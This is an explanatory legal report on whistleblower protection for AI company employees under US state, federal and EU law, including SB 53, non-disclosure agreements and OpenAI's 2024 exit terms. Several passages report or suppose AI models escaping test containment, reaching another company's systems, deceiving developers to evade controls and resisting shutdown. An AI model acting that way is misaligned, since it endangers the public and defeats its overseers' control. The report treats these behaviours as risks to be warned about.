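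Section 1102.5 protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, and no general law prohibits a company from building a model that can escape from a test. LawAI describes a more extreme case, in which a company releases a model after tests show that it can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. Unless the release broke some law, section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who reported it.

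The section also does not stop a company from acting against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a full technical account of how the model escapes might contain some. It covers only employees, although AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models and look for dangerous behaviour. An employee who wins can receive a civil penalty of up to $10,000 on top of other remedies. That sum is trivial for a large AI company, so damages and legal fees are a stronger deterrent.

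The engineer could also claim that her dismissal violated public policy. In California, as in most states, that policy must come from existing law, so she would again have to find a law that covers her warning. Such claims sometimes succeed when the whistleblowing made the public safer, according to LawAI, but even a lawyer often cannot predict how a court will rule. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, also mentions the claim as possible, but argues that employees need to know in advance that they will not lose their jobs.

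She would be much better protected if she worked in the company's New York office. Under section 740 (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*), she would need only a reasonable belief that an "activity, policy or practice" of her employer posed a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The decision to release the model is a company practice, although the model's ability to escape is not itself one. She could describe the danger specifically because she knows which flaw the model uses to escape and when the company plans to release the model.

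A court might still ask whether the danger is to public health or safety. The danger from a model that could break into a hospital's computers would probably qualify, but the danger from one that could only disrupt a software company's website might not. If she won, she could get her job back and recover lost wages and legal fees, plus punitive damages if the company had acted maliciously. She would have two years to sue and could ask for a jury. If the court found that her case had no basis in law or fact, it could order her to pay the company's legal fees.

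Illinois also protects employees who report danger, provided they believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they call New York the only state that protects more than reports of legal violations. But neither state's law gives much protection to the engineer in San Francisco, even if her teammates in New York or Chicago have seen the same test results.

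The Occupational Safety and Health Act is also unlikely to protect an employee who warns that a model can reach outside computers. It forbids employers to retaliate against workers who complain about workplace safety, but such a model endangers people outside the company rather than its employees. An employee who warned that a model was controlling laboratory robots unsafely would have a better claim, but only 30 days to file it.

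### Which AI developers are public companies

Sarbanes-Oxley could also protect the warning to her manager, but usually only if the company is publicly traded. Two more leading AI developers came under the law when they listed on the stock market in 2026.

| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Does Sarbanes-Oxley cover its staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a public company | Yes |
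| Meta | Public company | Yes |
| Microsoft | Public company | Yes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, public since June 12, 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Public since November 19, 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Private | Only in special cases |

The SpaceX date comes from Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* and the Anthropic date from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. It has since postponed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A confidential filing alone does not give a company's employees whistleblower protection under Sarbanes-Oxley.

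OpenAI's staff could try to rely on *Lawson v. FMR*, because OpenAI sells its services to many public companies and might count as their contractor. But it is unclear how close the link to a public company must be, and an engineer whose warning had nothing to do with a particular customer would have a weak case.

Even at a public company, the engineer would have to connect the escape with fraud or a broken SEC rule, most likely by pointing to what the company told its investors. Anthropic's prospectus shows why this could be hard. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes a warning that Anthropic's models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". According to Business Today, the prospectus also says that the models could try to resist shutdown or conceal information. Investors given such warnings will struggle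 to show that a company hid the general risk from them.

A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it knows that it already has. If the engineer's company told investors that it had never lost control of a model in testing, and she had records of an escape, she could reasonably suspect securities fraud. Sarbanes-Oxley would protect her for warning her manager if she made clear that she was also concerned about what the company had told investors. If she discussed only the technical flaw, the company could argue that she had never reported fraud.

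### The warning to a government agency

Which laws protect the engineer depends partly on which agency she contacts. If she writes to California's attorney general, section 1102.5 covers the letter as long as she suspects a violation. Sarbanes-Oxley does not, because it covers reports to government only when they go to Congress or a federal agency. Her earlier warning to her manager would keep whatever protection it had.

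Dodd-Frank protects an AI company employee who writes to the SEC about a possible securities violation, even if the company is private. This matters most at OpenAI, which is trying to raise up to $20 billion from investors. A company that lies about its safety record to raise money may be committing securities fraud whether or not its shares trade on an exchange. To be protected under *Digital Realty*, an OpenAI employee who suspected such fraud would have to contact the SEC before being fired.

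On September 17, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices directly to the state through a secure portal. Workers can report anonymously, and the alert did not name any company, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). In November, James announced a new unit to enforce the state's AI laws. It appears to be the first US state enforcement team that deals only with AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

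The portal gives employees somewhere to send a warning, but it does not change their protection from retaliation. The engineer could use it from San Francisco, since section 1102.5 does not require her to choose a Californian agency, but she would still need to suspect a violation. Anonymity might protect her better than the law, because a company cannot easily punish someone it cannot identify. But her company could probably guess who had sent the warning, because she had complained to her manager a week earlier.

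If an AI company has a federal contract or grant, its employees might be protected even when they don't report a violation, since the contractor statute also protects reports of danger. A similar statute covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing*, employers also may not use an internal confidentiality agreement to prohibit whistleblowing.

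This may be the best federal protection available to the engineer, but it depends on the company's work for the federal government, which can end. The government moved to restrict Anthropic's federal work after the company opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. Anthropic won most of one case in August 2026, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk. If a company loses all its federal work, its employees may lose this protection for any reports they make afterward.

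The Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, so the engineer could not rely on it, although a federal scientist who tested the same model and reported the same flaw could do so without any contract.

### The warning to a journalist

None of the laws in the table protects her conversation with the journalist. Her earlier warnings remain protected, but the article gives the company another reason to fire her. In New York, the company has a defence if it can show that it acted for reasons other than the protected reports. In California, once she shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have fired her anyway. It may well be able to prove this after its test results have appeared in a newspaper.

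The National Labor Relations Act is a possible exception. It protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, even if they have no union, and it can cover what they tell the press. But the engineer acted alone, and she was worried about the public rather than her own working conditions. She would have a better case if several engineers had protested together that managers were punishing staff who reported failed tests, because that complaint is about how the company treats its workers. The act excludes supervisors, so it might not cover an engineer who manages a team.

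### Do newer laws turn safety failures into violations?

The requirement that an employee suspect a legal violation matters less if more safety failures are illegal, and legislators and state attorneys general have been moving in that direction. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this is the law's main success for whistleblowers. Any employee in California who reasonably believes that the company has broken one of these duties can report it under section 1102.5.

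Suppose the engineer's company is large enough for these duties to apply, and it promises in its framework to fix any containment failure before releasing a model. If it releases a model without fixing such a failure, it breaks that promise, and she has a violation to report. If the company promises only to consider test results carefully, she probably has none. Companies write their own frameworks, so a company that promises less gives its employees fewer violations to report.

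The engineer's timing is also a problem, because section 1102.5 covers information that "discloses a violation", and three weeks before the release the company has not yet broken its promise. It is unclear whether a planned violation is enough. The section more clearly protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that "would result in" a violation, so she might be safer refusing to approve the release than warning someone about it.

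SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but this is unlikely to help her before anyone is hurt. Losing control of a model generally counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. It can count earlier if, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, the model deceives the company to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An escape through an ordinary software flaw may involve no deception.

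Older laws may be more useful. A legal briefing on Mondaq lists several that New York's attorney general could use against AI companies, including the SHIELD Act, a state law that requires reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. A dangerous practice can violate a requirement to be "reasonable" even if no rule mentions AI. If the model could expose New Yorkers' personal data, the engineer could argue that her company's weak containment already violated the SHIELD Act.

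The hacking law is harder to apply, because it mainly targets people who break into computers on purpose. For example, the OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems during a test that OpenAI had meant to contain. But an employee who reports such a break-in needs only reasonable cause to believe it was a crime, not proof. That belief is easier to support if the break-in followed an ignored warning, because it then looks much less like an accident.

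State attorneys general have also used consumer protection law against AI companies. Many of their lawsuits concern harmful chatbot conversations, but Legal 500 reports that a few states have sued or are considering suing over AI agents that unexpectedly got into other organizations' websites. These cases could help future whistleblowers even if the states lose some of them, because an engineer who believes a similar intrusion is illegal is more likely to seem reasonable if a state has already argued the same in court.

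This process usually starts only after someone has suffered harm. Gantt gives the example of an employee who learns that a chatbot can make users emotionally attached to it and contribute to psychotic episodes. A few years ago, that employee would have struggled to name a law the company was breaking. New York now requires AI chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). An employee who sees a company making no such effort therefore has a violation to report.

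Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents. Employees will then be able to report more of the failures that lawmakers already know about, especially at companies that have made detailed promises.

The newer duties help least when a danger is unfamiliar and has not yet harmed anyone, which is when a warning could do the most good. The engineer in San Francisco might then have to rely on SB 53's separate protection for some safety staff. It covers dangers that break no law, but only if they could be catastrophic. Her colleague in New York could report a much smaller danger under section 740.

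## What do the new AI laws in the states and in Europe add?

California's SB 53 protects some AI company employees who warn about a danger even if nobody has broken a law, which section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code does not. SB 53's whistleblower chapter, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the same code, took effect on January 1, 2026. Illinois has copied much of the chapter, while New York dropped similar protections from its AI law. The European Union protects people who report concerns about AI under a general whistleblower law.

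### Who can report a danger in California

The right belongs to "covered employees", whom the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include the losses of control and the deception described earlier. They also include unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves) if that access leads to death, injury or property damage.

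It is unclear who the definition covers. LawAI thinks it could cover anyone responsible for information security, because they help keep intruders away from the weights, or it could cover only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. The San Francisco engineer in the earlier example tests whether models can escape, so she would probably qualify under either reading, but a colleague who trains the models and happens to see her results might not.

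A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's safety duties or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of shares does not count as damage. The model must also do one of three things:

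- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The engineer's model can evade control, but she would also need grounds to think that an escape could do harm on this scale. She would not have to prove that a catastrophe would have followed. If her tests show that the model can break into the systems that run a power grid, she may well have those grounds. If the worst plausible result is $200 million of damage to other companies' computers, this part of SB 53 does not protect her warning.

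SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to her manager, another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem, the attorney general or a federal authority. It does not protect her if she talks to a journalist or to California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send their own incident reports to that office. LawAI points out that section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations to the office, but not those who report dangers that break no law.

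### One model above the threshold is enough

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (100 trillion trillion). The total includes the original training run and later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

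According to LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI qualified as large. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, whose revenue now counts towards xAI's total, so xAI is almost certainly large too.

Anthropic's position is less clear. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

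This does not exempt Anthropic from the law, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training, or even starting to train, a single model above the threshold. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the released models, so others may be larger. Vladimir Nesov, a participant in the LessWrong discussion, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's biggest models having used more. A company also remains a frontier developer if all its later models are smaller, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model.

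The whistleblower chapter then applies to every "foundation model" the company develops, meaning general-purpose models of any size, while SB 53's other duties mostly concern models above the threshold. If a frontier developer released a model that took half of 10^26 operations to train and published no safety information about it, an employee would have no breach of SB 53's publication rules to report, but a covered employee could still report a catastrophic danger from the model.

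The threshold matters more at a company that has never crossed it, because none of its staff have SB 53's protection, however capable its models are. Kaplan's figures suggest that a company can build very capable models while staying below the threshold. Employees may not know whether their employer is covered, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them.

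### Contracts, internal reports and lawsuits

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The statute does not use the word "void", but a company gains little from a clause it may not enforce. The ban resembles the SEC's Rule 21F-17, except that SB 53 also lets the employee sue. The statute does not mention former employees, so someone who has already left may have to argue that the ban still protects them.

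Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending one each year. Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any who are accused of wrongdoing in the report.

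LawAI expects that companies could often work out who made an anonymous report, especially if few people can use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. An employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger to use the channel, but must meet the stricter standard of "reasonable cause to believe" to be protected from retaliation. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel as the law allows, be identified and fired, and have no claim under SB 53.

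A lawsuit under SB 53 uses the same contributing-factor test as one under Sarbanes-Oxley and puts the same heavy burden of proof on the employer. A court may order a company that loses to pay the employee's legal fees.

The employee can also ask for an injunction, a court order that takes effect while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and it must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to speak. An appeal does not suspend the order. An injunction could help the engineer more than damages, because her model is due for release in three weeks and Trevor Murray waited more than five years for a verdict against UBS. But the injunction would address her treatment at work, and SB 53 gives her no right to stop the release.

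### What critics say, and how well the replies hold up

Most of the criticism is that the chapter covers too few people and dangers. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the chapter excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly address critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, but late amendments removed that protection, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

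The usual reply is that section 1102.5 still protects every other employee, and that SB 53 gives them more violations to report. A frontier developer generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. If it misses either deadline, any employee can report the failure and describe the incident in that report. A large developer also breaks the law if it materially changes its safety framework without publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days.

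That helps employees who know about a broken duty, but not the colleague who sees the engineer's test results and fears a catastrophe before any duty has been broken. It also doesn't help most contractors, although LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

The harm threshold is harder to defend. An engineer may be able to show that a model is dangerous but not to estimate whether it could injure 30 people or 300. The "single incident" requirement could exclude a model that harms hundreds of people separately. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however much damage it does. LawAI worries that employees who are unsure whether a danger is large enough will stay silent. New York's section 740 has no such threshold and, LawAI notes, can cover serious harm to even one person.

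The definition of a critical safety incident helps determine which employees are covered, and those employees can report a risk before any harm occurs. Luskin therefore goes too far in suggesting that harm must already have occurred. It hardly matters whether "Attorney General" means the state or the federal one, a question Luskin also raises, because the US attorney general is a federal authority anyway. A more serious problem is that "federal authority" may not include a member of Congress, to whom Sarbanes-Oxley explicitly allows reports.

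SB 53 does not say whether a dismissed employee can recover back pay, get the job back, or receive compensatory or punitive damages. Luskin expects long disputes over this. LawAI, however, reads the chapter as giving employees the usual remedies in California's Labor Code, and the statute does say that its remedies add to those in other state laws. Until a court decides, an employee considering a report cannot be sure what they would receive if they won a case.

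A company could also face a much smaller penalty for firing an employee who reported a misleading statement about its safety framework than for making the statement. A large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million for such a statement. Retaliation is not on the list of offences that carry this penalty, and LawAI puts the maximum state penalty for it at $10,000, although the employee could sue as well. Even $1 million is small for companies of this size. The late amendments reduced that maximum from $10 million.

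Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, SB 53 does not ban forced arbitration, so a company could try to keep a retaliation claim out of court. California probably could not have fixed this on its own, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements. A reliable ban would have to come from Congress.

The burden of proof in California's new AI law favours the employee. California already used a similar rule for reports of violations, so the new law only extends it to reports of catastrophic danger. OSHA applies the same test to complaints from finance employees, and it has not visibly helped them.

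Even if the law protects the engineer's job, her report may not stop the company from releasing the model. The attorney general may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but LawAI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene when a company has broken no law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The original bill protected whistleblowers, but legislators removed those provisions before it passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, preserves rights under other laws, so employees can still use section 740.

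New York has no AI whistleblower law, but this matters less to AI workers there than it seems to. The state's Section 740 already lets employees and individual contractors report dangers that fall far short of a catastrophe, whatever their job. In this respect, they have better protection than AI workers in California.

The RAISE Act's safety duties are much like California's, but companies have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. They must report to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also accept incident reports from the public. The office can write its own rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this power with California's law. Section 740 covers breaches of rules as well as statutes, so each new rule could widen what employees can report.

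Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its whistleblower section takes effect on January 1, 2027, and mostly repeats the wording of California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the anonymous internal reporting channel as an improvement on California's law, but California's law also requires one.

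| | California, SB 53 | Illinois | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has specific protection | Covered employees | Covered employees | Nobody |
| Dangers they can report | Catastrophic risk from any foundation model of a frontier developer | Catastrophic risk from a model above 10^26 operations | None |
| Government recipients | Attorney general or a federal authority | The same, plus the state emergency agency | None specified for whistleblowers |
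| Burden of proof on the employer | Clear and convincing evidence | Not mentioned | Not applicable |
| Injunctions and legal fees | Yes | Not mentioned | Not applicable |
| Company's usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for breaking safety duties | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes one clear improvement by letting covered employees report a danger to the emergency agency that receives the companies' own reports. But it is unclear who would enforce the ban on retaliation, because the act creates no private right to sue over violations and does not include retaliation among the offences for which the attorney general can seek a penalty.

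An employee who loses a job in Illinois would probably have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new AI law leaves intact. That act already covers reports of danger, so the AI law adds less than it appears to. It mainly adds the internal reporting channel, the notices and the limits on contracts.

The Illinois act may also contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests if they are "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower provisions are in section 20. A court might treat this as an obvious error. Until the legislature corrects it, a cautious employee would have reason to ask a lawyer before signing a report to the state.

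Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. The auditor must be able to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Employees who know that their company has withheld such materials would have another violation to report.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in a long list of fields. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act, starting on August 2, 2026. Before then, the directive covered people who reported such breaches only if the breach also fell under a field already on the list, such as product safety or data protection.

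The directive protects many more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and volunteers. It also covers a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation at work because of the report. LawAI considers SB 53's lack of protection for relatives a weakness, because spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

European protection still depends on a breach of the law, but the directive defines a breach more broadly than California does. It includes breaches that are very likely to happen and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act also has rules that the developer of a dangerous model could break before the model hurts anyone. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model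 has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Suppose the engineer worked in the company's Paris office. If the company planned to sell the model in the EU without addressing its ability to escape, she could report that it was about to neglect its duty to reduce systemic risk. She would not need to show that 51 people might be hurt. If the company then fired her, it would have to prove that it had a proper reason unrelated to her report, and it could not rely on a contract waiving her rights.

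The directive might even protect her for talking to the journalist, which none of the American laws discussed here would do. It protects a public disclosure if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. It also protects someone who goes public after reporting to the authorities and receiving no appropriate response in time, normally within three months. With a release three weeks away, she would have to rely on a reasonable belief that there is such a danger.

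The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous. An encrypted inbox lets the office report on its progress and ask further questions without learning who sent the tip. Those questions matter when the evidence is technical and the first message leaves something out.

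Someone in San Francisco can use the channel, and the AI Act applies to American companies that put their models on the European market. But European countries implement the directive's protection from dismissal through national laws, which an employee with a Californian job and contract would struggle to use against an American employer. Section 1102.5 would not protect her for reporting a breach of European law, because it covers only violations of federal, state and local law. She would be safer if she could also identify an American rule that the company had broken and report that to an American agency.

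### Use so far

No retaliation lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower chapter was publicly known by early December 2026. Lawsuits are a poor measure of how many employees have used the chapter, because their reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law and internal reports stay inside the company. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and the European protection for reports under the AI Act began only four months ago.

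Starting January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymized information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It will not count employees who decided not to report, so a low number of reports could mean that companies are handling problems well, that few people qualify, or that those who do are afraid to come forward.

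## What legal risk does an AI company employee run under a non-disclosure agreement?

If whistleblower laws do not protect what an employee discloses, the company can sue them for breach of contract as well as dismiss them. The risk depends on what the employee signed, what they reveal and to whom.

### Confidentiality, exit, equity and arbitration terms

People often use "NDA" for several different terms, which an employee may accept years apart.

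| Term | When the employee usually accepts it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | On joining | Forbids revealing the company's confidential information, even after leaving |
| Exit agreement | On leaving, usually in return for money | Gives up legal claims against the company, and may include a non-disparagement clause |
| Equity terms | With each grant of shares or units | May let the company cancel vested equity, which the employee has already earned, or block its sale |
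| Arbitration clause | On joining or leaving | Sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court |

Suppose the San Francisco engineer in the earlier example resigns. Her confidentiality agreement forbids her to publish the tests in which the model escaped, but she can still use public facts to argue that the company releases models too quickly. If she also signs a non-disparagement clause, she cannot make that argument either. The equity terms could let the company punish her without going to court, and an arbitration clause could keep the dispute private.

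### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024. He refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although TIME reports that refusing put about $2 million of equity at risk, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticize OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets.

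The journalist Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit terms in Vox on May 17, 2024. According to a passage Willison quotes from the report, the agreement banned former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement or broke it could lose all their vested equity.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized the next day. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper (2024), in a second report for Vox, published documents that made the latter claim hard to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity, and they contained several provisions for taking it away. He may not have read every clause, but OpenAI did not explain how the provisions got there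 without his knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the exit provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units. But in two cases Piper reviewed, OpenAI sent exit papers that expired after seven days. One person who asked for two more weeks was warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

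Another former employee rejected the first agreement and found a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him that he could not take part in future "tender events" unless he signed. A tender offer is an organized sale in which staff of a private company can sell their shares. There may be no other practical way to turn the shares into cash, so someone excluded from these sales could keep $2 million in units and be unable to sell any of them. The incorporation papers gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell and let it reduce a dismissed employee's holdings to zero.

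It is unclear whether a court would have enforced the exit agreement. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and Piper found that OpenAI offered only equity the employee had already earned. OpenAI could have replied that the equity had always been conditional on signing a release. But a release of legal claims need not include a lifelong ban on criticism, and an employee might reasonably have assumed it wouldn't. Few people would risk millions of dollars on winning that argument, so the clause could keep them from speaking even if it was invalid.

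Within a week of the first report, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause bound both sides. Altman later said the company had also voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, according to a Washington Post story in the Press Herald (2024).

These promises did not mention the threat to block sales. A spokesperson told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but did not say whether they could sell regardless of what they had signed. The threat would be much weaker if OpenAI went public, because former staff could then sell on the stock market once any initial restrictions had ended. Anthropic's staff are already closer to being able to do this since its listing.

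### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, including four current employees, who all signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

The letter made two complaints. Confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company that might be ignoring them, and ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

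- no agreements against risk-related criticism, and no retaliation for it through vested equity
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization
- freedom to raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- no retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

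The last principle is the most controversial, since the others could leave a company's confidentiality agreements largely intact. A company could reasonably object that it would not know in advance what staff might publish, and some technical details about a dangerous model would help an attacker. The letter partly answers this by accepting that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. But it does not say who decides whether a process has failed. If the board considers and rejects an employee's warning, the employee and the board may disagree about whether the process worked.

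### The complaint to the SEC

One or more OpenAI whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the SEC in June 2024 and sent a letter to its chairman on July 1. Their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, described the allegations in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). OpenAI's agreements allegedly had non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC, and required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The agreements were also allegedly confidential themselves and made staff give up whistleblower awards.

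If the allegations were accurate, the SEC had a strong case under Rule 21F-17. It had already penalized KBR for requiring employees to get consent before disclosing information, and Monolith for having employees waive whistleblower awards. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing an NDA, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell current and former staff about their right to report.

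According to the whistleblowers' lawyer, the SEC responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether an investigation had begun (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). On August 1, Senator Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He also asked how often employees had sought permission to speak to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had given it. OpenAI replied publicly that its policy protected reports to any government agency and that it had updated its documents. Grassley's staff had requested those documents in July and had not yet received them.

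No SEC penalty against OpenAI over these agreements was publicly known by early December 2026. The SEC can end an investigation without announcing it, so this does not prove that it rejected the complaint. OpenAI's changes would not have fully protected it from a penalty, since Foot Locker paid one after starting to fix its contracts unprompted. But at Foot Locker's rate of about $1,000 per agreement, even 1,000 improper agreements would have cost OpenAI only about $1 million.

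In May, before the whistleblowers complained to the SEC, OpenAI promised to drop the non-disparagement clauses. It did so mainly because of Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage. The complaint may have influenced later revisions to the confidentiality terms.

### What the main developers promise now

OpenAI has kept its confidentiality agreements. In describing its whistleblower policy, the company distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Citing the importance of its technology to national security, it still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. That exception may therefore give little help to an employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law.

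OpenAI expanded its *Raising Concerns Policy* in January 2026. The policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category from misconduct and includes sections on retaliation and external reporting. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies and had given OpenAI detailed advice on the earlier version, so it was partly judging how OpenAI had responded to that advice.

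Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). In the institute's survey the following year, OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic and xAI had unpublished policies (*Whistleblowing policies*, 2025).

Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) also scored eight developers on whether their policies explicitly say that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. One developer scored 10, two scored 7 and the other five scored zero. On a separate measure, three scored 10 for protecting people who go to the media responsibly after other channels fail or when danger is imminent. That protection goes further than the American statutes discussed earlier. But a company can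 usually rewrite its policy, and an employee may struggle to enforce it in court. An employee relying on the policy would be safer if their contract repeated its protections.

### What an employee who speaks can face

**Dismissal** is the most likely consequence, because most employment is at will. If the employee has also made protected reports, a breach of confidentiality gives the company a lawful reason to cite for the dismissal. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

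A dismissed employee usually loses her unvested equity even without a special clause, because she stops earning shares when she leaves. If an engineer had $2 million in vested equity and another $1 million due to vest over the next two years, she would lose the $1 million immediately. The company could take back the $2 million only if her equity terms allowed it. OpenAI's old terms did, although the company says it never used them.

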